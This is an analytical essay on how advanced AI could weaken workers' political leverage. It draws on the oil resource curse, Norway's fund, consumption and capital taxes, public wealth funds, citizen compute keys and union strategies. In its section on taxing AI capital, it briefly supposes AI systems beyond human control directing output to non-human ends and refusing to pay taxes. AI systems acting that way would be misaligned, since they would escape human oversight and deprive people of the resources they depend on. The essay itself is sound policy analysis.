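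Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They agreed that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit until governments in developing countries gained control of their oil industries in the 1970s. That change explains the conflicting results fairly well, though an effect that appears in only one period is weaker evidence for a general law. It also suggests that who receives the income matters, not only whether the income depends on labor.

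Countries that were already democratic when they found oil seem to have done better. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after major discoveries, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand largely avoided this. Norway is the best-known case. The evidence that oil income helps autocrats stay in power is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies.

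Oil-rich autocracies also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they fear a revolt that could win popular support, as Oman's rulers did. Neither government needed most of its people's labor, so a need for labor cannot explain the difference.

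### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Like oil, AI could produce a lot of income with few workers. This would mainly change where governments get their revenue. Most governments rely far more on taxing people's earnings and spending than on corporate taxes, which made up only about 12 percent of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If profits from AI replaced wages, governments would instead depend on a small number of companies for revenue.

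AI differs from oil in ways that could make the problem worse. Oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, but advanced AI could do those jobs too. Oil runs out and its price fluctuates, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. Drago and Laine expect this incentive to be much weaker with AI, because AI will keep improving. Oil states also buy technology and military protection from countries that still depend on workers, and there might be no such countries left if every country automated.

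Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Many oil states were autocratic before they became rich, but AI is also arriving in old democracies with independent courts and competing parties. In most oil states the government controls the oil, whereas private companies own most of today's advanced AI. A government does not automatically control those companies' income and has to tax it. That could limit the government's power over citizens or give the companies power over the government.

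The oil evidence also comes from countries where resource income replaced only part of the income from work. It shows that governments can become less accountable when they need their people less, but it is weak evidence of how much further accountability would fall if they hardly needed anyone.

### Using leverage before it disappears

People might resist before they lose their leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In their account, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, but new technologies have often provoked movements that changed how people used them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

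Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder just as it became more necessary. Jedlička is right that they don't show people would fail to resist. As long as important tasks still need people, strikes and protests hurt rulers and owners.

In several of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise for years and then collapse as machines take over the last tasks. This timing is a problem because people would have the strongest reason to protest only once their work no longer mattered, when they would have less leverage than they had while they were doing well.

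Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that people whose power is temporary should demand lasting rights instead of one-time payments. In the 19th century, the vote was lasting enough because it was hard to take back. Automated armies and police could make taking it back much easier, so rights won during the transition would have to survive without the threat that won them.

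## Whether votes, ownership and taxes can protect people without labor's leverage

Established democracies already support millions of people who do not work. Retired people cannot strike, but politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, because retired people vote. Parties would still need the votes of people whose jobs machines had taken, so competition between parties could continue to protect them.

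Pensions are an imperfect test of whether people can be protected without labor's leverage. Workers accept paying for pensions partly because they expect to need one themselves, and most retired people have relatives who still work. After full automation, people without jobs would have no large group of workers to take their side.

Growth would at least make it cheap to support people. Paying everyone half of today's average income would cost half of today's output, but only 5 percent of output once the economy had grown tenfold, which would take less than 17 years at 15 percent a year. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that redistribution should also become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep much of their earnings to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see income from inherited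 capital as less deserved than wages.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives a political reason to expect redistribution. Most countries tax dividends and profits against the advice of standard theory, and Weinzierl thinks they do so because such taxes make people more willing to accept the economic system. That reason would become stronger as the owners of AI became richer.

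Governments that can afford to be generous are not always generous, as the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows. The case that people will keep political power after their labor loses its leverage therefore depends on institutions that already work, and on people securing their claims while rulers and owners still need them.

### Norway's oil fund

Autor and Kausik cite Norway as a counterexample to the resource curse, because it is a democracy and invests its oil revenue in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and owns large stakes in the oil fields. The fund, which parliament set up in 1990, invests only abroad. The government is supposed to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which it now puts at 3 percent a year after inflation. In 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per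 Norwegian, so 3 percent comes to over $10,000 per person a year. The money goes into the government's budget, not to individuals.

Norway had competitive elections, independent courts and an effective civil service before it found oil. Many of the countries where companies are now building AI have them too.

Oil fields, however, cannot move, and they earned far more than companies needed to make drilling worthwhile, so Norway could tax them heavily without losing the industry. A data center is hard to move once built, but its owner can build the next one in another country. Competition between AI companies might also leave little profit to tax beyond what investors require.

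The biggest difference is that Norwegians kept working. Their government still needed them to pay taxes, staff its offices and defend the country. Norway is good evidence that voters with leverage can claim income that hardly depends on their labor and save much of it for later generations. It doesn't show whether they would have kept that income after losing their leverage, so it supports acting early more than relying on democracy later.

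Countries without leading AI companies could copy Norway by buying shares in foreign ones. But they would have to find the money without an oil windfall and rely on foreign governments to respect their ownership.

### Moving taxes from labor to consumption

According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment supplied about 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in the United Kingdom. These taxes cannot raise more than labor's share of income, so if that share fell to 6 percent, even a 100 percent tax rate would raise at most 6 percent of output.

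*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes relying mainly on consumption taxes as labor's share falls. A consumption tax with a constant rate does not discourage saving. With a 20 percent tax, someone who has $120 can buy $100 worth of goods today. If they invest the money at 10 percent instead, they will have $132 next year, enough to buy $110 worth, so the reward for waiting is still 10 percent. A 50 percent tax on investment income would cut that reward to 5 percent. A consumption tax also taxes existing fortunes when their owners spend them.

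Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same principle to AI. Governments could tax households' use of chatbots and robot services, but they should not yet tax the chips and robots that businesses use for production, because that would discourage investment.

If households invested 56 percent of output, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, a 50 percent consumption tax would raise about 15 percent of output. That is three times what the payment described above would cost after tenfold growth.

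This revenue could also run out if AI systems came to control capital and used most output for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital in that case to harvesting a growing forest, because the more people take now, the less there will be later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

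The Euler equation for saving gives the same result when η is 1. Untaxed capital grows at the rate A − d if its owners reinvest everything, but people would prefer consumption and capital to grow at A − d − δ, so they should tax capital at the rate δ. With A = 0.5 and d = 0.10, the tax collects 8 percent of output and lowers growth from 40 to 36 percent a year. Weinzierl asks why AI systems beyond human control would agree to pay it, which the model doesn't explain.

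Taxes can fund payments that replace lost wages, but the owners still control the machines. Dorrell warns that a government financed by a few technology companies might listen to them more than to voters.

### The dispute over taxing capital

A consumption tax also does little to stop wealth from concentrating. In the past, accumulation by the rich limited itself, because more capital lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this limit and make Piketty's prediction of ever-growing inequality come true, though they think it was wrong about the past.

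Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest national figure on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But the rich save more than other people and can invest in private companies that most people cannot, so the gap would keep widening. Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

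Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labor's share would fall to zero only in an extreme case, in which capital keeps earning more than its depreciation plus the return savers require, however much capital accumulates. If AI hardware lost 30 percent of its value a year and savers required 3 percent, each unit of capital would have to produce at least 0.33 units of output a year forever, about what capital produces today with workers' help.

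This hurdle is lower than it looks, because when hardware quickly becomes obsolete, the same money buys a better replacement. Albrecht also calls perfect substitution between capital and labor a knife-edge case, but in the task models it is the normal result once machines can do every task at a finite cost.

Albrecht's argument about wages is more convincing. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax, capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and production is Cobb–Douglas with a capital share of one third. If the government takes half of capital's income after depreciation, people save less until capital again earns them 5 percent after tax. The capital stock ends up 46 percent smaller and wages 18 percent lower. Workers lose wages equal to 12 percent of the original output, but the tax raises only 9 percent, so workers are worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Dorrell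 reports a similar finding from economists at the International Monetary Fund. In their model of the United Kingdom, a 15 percent tax on capital income costs households more than twice what it raises.

Once machines are perfect substitutes for people, the wage no longer depends on the amount of capital, so the tax cannot lower it in this way. It slows growth instead, and Trammell and Patel accept that this would make a capital tax much more inefficient than it is today. With Korinek and Suh's parameters and an initial output of 100, the Euler equation gives:

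| Tax on capital's income after depreciation | Annual growth | Revenue at first | Revenue after 20 years | Revenue after 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16% | 8 | 156 | 3,030 |
| 25% | 13% | 20 | 230 | 2,656 |
| 50% | 8% | 40 | 186 | 869 |

A high capital tax is a bad way to help workers while production still needs their labor. After full automation, a high tax can support people well, but a moderate one eventually supports them better.

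Albrecht also mentions economist Basil Halperin's reply that governments could still tax consumption or land. A land tax would raise little at first, since it cannot exceed landowners' income, and all natural resources together earn less than 5 percent of total income. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would be efficient in an AK economy. They still want to tax capital, because otherwise a few people would eventually own nearly all of it. A consumption tax may be enough if the aim is only to give everyone a good income. Their case for a capital tax is strongest if concentrated ownership is itself a danger to democracy.

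Fast growth would also make capital harder to tax, because investors could shift it abroad more quickly by reinvesting their returns there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, reinvests all returns in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years at a 5 percent return, but after little more than a year at 40 percent. Today other countries can put pressure on tax havens because the havens' economies are small. Trammell and Patel fear that a fully automated haven could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

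### Giving everyone a share of the capital

Governments could also spread ownership before inequality grows. Korinek and Lockwood list public wealth funds that invest in AI, "windfall clauses" in which companies promise to share exceptional profits, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in AI companies.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these ideas with various taxes. In its model, hardware, including chips and robots, is a gross complement to cognitive work, which either people or AI can do. Once AI can do all the cognitive work, software becomes abundant, hardware limits output, and nearly all income goes to the owners of hardware.

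If the elasticity of substitution between hardware and cognitive work is 0.5 and each starts with half of income, a hundredfold increase in cognitive work relative to hardware cuts cognitive work's share to 1 percent. A 50 percent tax on AI software would then raise half a percent of output, while the same tax on hardware would raise almost half of output. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a "token tax" on the use of AI models would eventually become useless, but that universal basic capital, or a basic income paid from capital taxes, could reduce inequality permanently.

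Growiec and colleagues prefer basic capital to a basic income because its payments grow with the economy automatically. Under a basic income, the owners of capital could lobby to make payments grow more slowly than their profits. Growiec and colleagues also discuss AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which would cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. They find that this works like a capital tax combined with a basic income, but is harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

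The model does not include decisions to save or invest, so it leaves out the loss of growth shown in the table. It also assumes that inequality within each type of asset stays constant, whereas Trammell and Patel expect it to grow. It barely covers market power, though a company with the only leading AI model might keep a large share of income even if that AI cost almost nothing to run.

Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would concentrate again. A public fund also has to reinvest to keep its share of capital. If it owned 20 percent of all capital and paid out everything it earned, while other owners' capital grew by 18 percent a year, its share would fall below 1 percent within 20 years. If owners reinvest 56 percent of output, the fund could pay out only about 9 percent of output a year and still keep its 20 percent share.

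Whether such a fund gives people power depends on who votes its shares. If the government appoints the managers, officials gain control over AI companies and citizens receive only income. If citizens vote the shares, they have some influence over the companies even when the government ignores them, as long as courts enforce shareholders' rights.

### A right to switch off computing power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that a government can later stop sharing wealth. They suggest giving each person a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or rent out. People could then refuse to supply compute, much as workers can refuse to work.

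Giving citizens the keys to compute could restore a lot of leverage. If they held the keys to 30 percent of all compute, and output were proportional to compute, withholding it would cut output by 30 percent. In the earlier example with perfect substitutes and plentiful capital, a general strike cut output by 0.15 percent.

The right would have to cover new chips too. If total computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and new chips needed no key, the citizens' share would fall from 30 percent to under 2 percent in three years. People who lived on the rent from their keys could not withhold the keys for long without savings, and those who had signed long leases could not withhold them at all. A government could also force people to hand over their keys, or order manufacturers to build chips that ignore them. The proposal would make it harder to take away people's income, but it would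 still depend on courts and police.

### Keeping labor valuable

Steering technology is the only one of these approaches that tries to preserve labor's own leverage. Bell and Korinek suggest using public research funding to favor AI that helps workers, strengthening unions, and ending tax advantages for machines over people. Dorrell, citing Acemoglu, reports that US taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of labor but only about 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment. A firm can therefore save money by using a machine that costs up to 19 percent more than the worker before tax. Equal taxes would prevent this wasteful automation, but they would make little difference once machines cost half as much as people.

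Unions have already won some protection against AI and automation, using the bargaining power they had because employers still needed their members. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and got a contract that limits how studios can use AI-written material. American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automation in 2024 but won protection against fully automated equipment.

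Rising wages make automation more profitable, so steering becomes more expensive over time, and Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless as a permanent solution. Steering could still give people more years to use their leverage.

As long as some workers are still needed, they could help compensate those who lose out. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers whom AI complements and workers whom it replaces. In the model, taxing the first group to compensate the second can leave both better off. The necessary tax rate first rises as the losers' wages fall, then declines because the winners' wages grow faster. Taxing workers may not be enough if most of the gains go to capital. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, cognitive workers lose nearly as much as other workers gain, so compensating them would take almost all of that gain unless the owners of capital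 contributed.

### What voters and AI companies want

In the spring of 2026, few Americans were demanding anything like these policies. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay published that May, AI was not among voters' 20 most important issues in a January survey, and no more than 1 percent named it as their top issue in an April Fox News poll. State bills on AI and work mostly dealt with worker surveillance, automated hiring and firing, and data collection, and none prepared for mass unemployment.

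The AI companies proposed more than the politicians did. The essay reports that OpenAI suggested a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and a tax on robots. In October 2025, Anthropic had already suggested wealth funds, taxes on compute, and help for displaced workers.

The essay argues that such offers are unlikely to lead to a lasting settlement. The New Deal and the British welfare state came out of political conflict, and a plan by the companies that cause the disruption would lack legitimacy. The essay predicts a real backlash once unemployment has risen by two percentage points, which it calls a guess, and people blame AI. Until then, the companies should publish better data on job losses and could commit to share profits automatically if unemployment passes a set level. An automatic trigger would let people use the leverage they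 have now to secure help they may need later, but only if a future government or company could not cancel it.

Money may also fail to satisfy people. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the study. Most workers said they would leave their job if guaranteed their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120 percent of it. Workers who mainly value their pay support redistribution most strongly. Expecting AI to harm jobs in one's industry is linked to a stronger sense that politics is rigged, especially among workers who value work for its purpose, companionship or status.

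These are correlations, but they fit earlier research that found automation increased support for right-wing populist parties, even where governments compensated workers. So people who lose their jobs to AI may not form a united movement for redistribution. Weinzierl would rather subsidize meaningful work than pay a basic income, but subsidized jobs would not restore labor's leverage if the economy did not need the work.

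### Who would defend the agreement?

All these policies need someone to enforce them after most people have lost the power to strike. A parliament can repeal a basic income, spend a public fund or cancel citizens' shares. Putting these rights in a constitution makes them harder to remove, but only if officials obey the courts.

The order in which machines replace people affects whether workers can demand lasting rights while they still have leverage. In the extreme scenario for 2030, displaced office workers would have a reason to demand those rights while employers still depended on electricians, nurses and drivers. If wages instead kept rising until machines took over the last tasks, workers would not have that reason until employers no longer needed them.

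Trammell and Patel argue that people could keep power even without being needed, because the ability to cause destruction is also a source of power. They hope for a system in which ordinary people could do enough harm to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. This is the weakest part of their case for democracy, because a threat that any angry person can carry out gives the most influence to the most reckless people, not to the majority. It would also give governments a strong reason to expand surveillance.

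Rivalry among the powerful is a more promising safeguard. Competing politicians, generals and company owners benefit from courts and elections that limit their rivals, and each may also seek public support. In such a system, ordinary people could keep their rights even if they couldn't stop production, much as retired people do now. Bell and Korinek recommend strict antitrust enforcement, public financing of election campaigns and limits on moving between government and industry jobs, which would help keep any one group from dominating.

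That safeguard would fail if one company or government office controlled both the leading AI systems and an automated army. It could ignore an election, and no rival would be strong enough to resist. Wealth funds and taxes can't prevent this. Preventing it would require rules that divide control over armed machines among several institutions and keep enough people in the chain of command who can refuse an illegal order. Governments would have to adopt those rules while they still need human soldiers.
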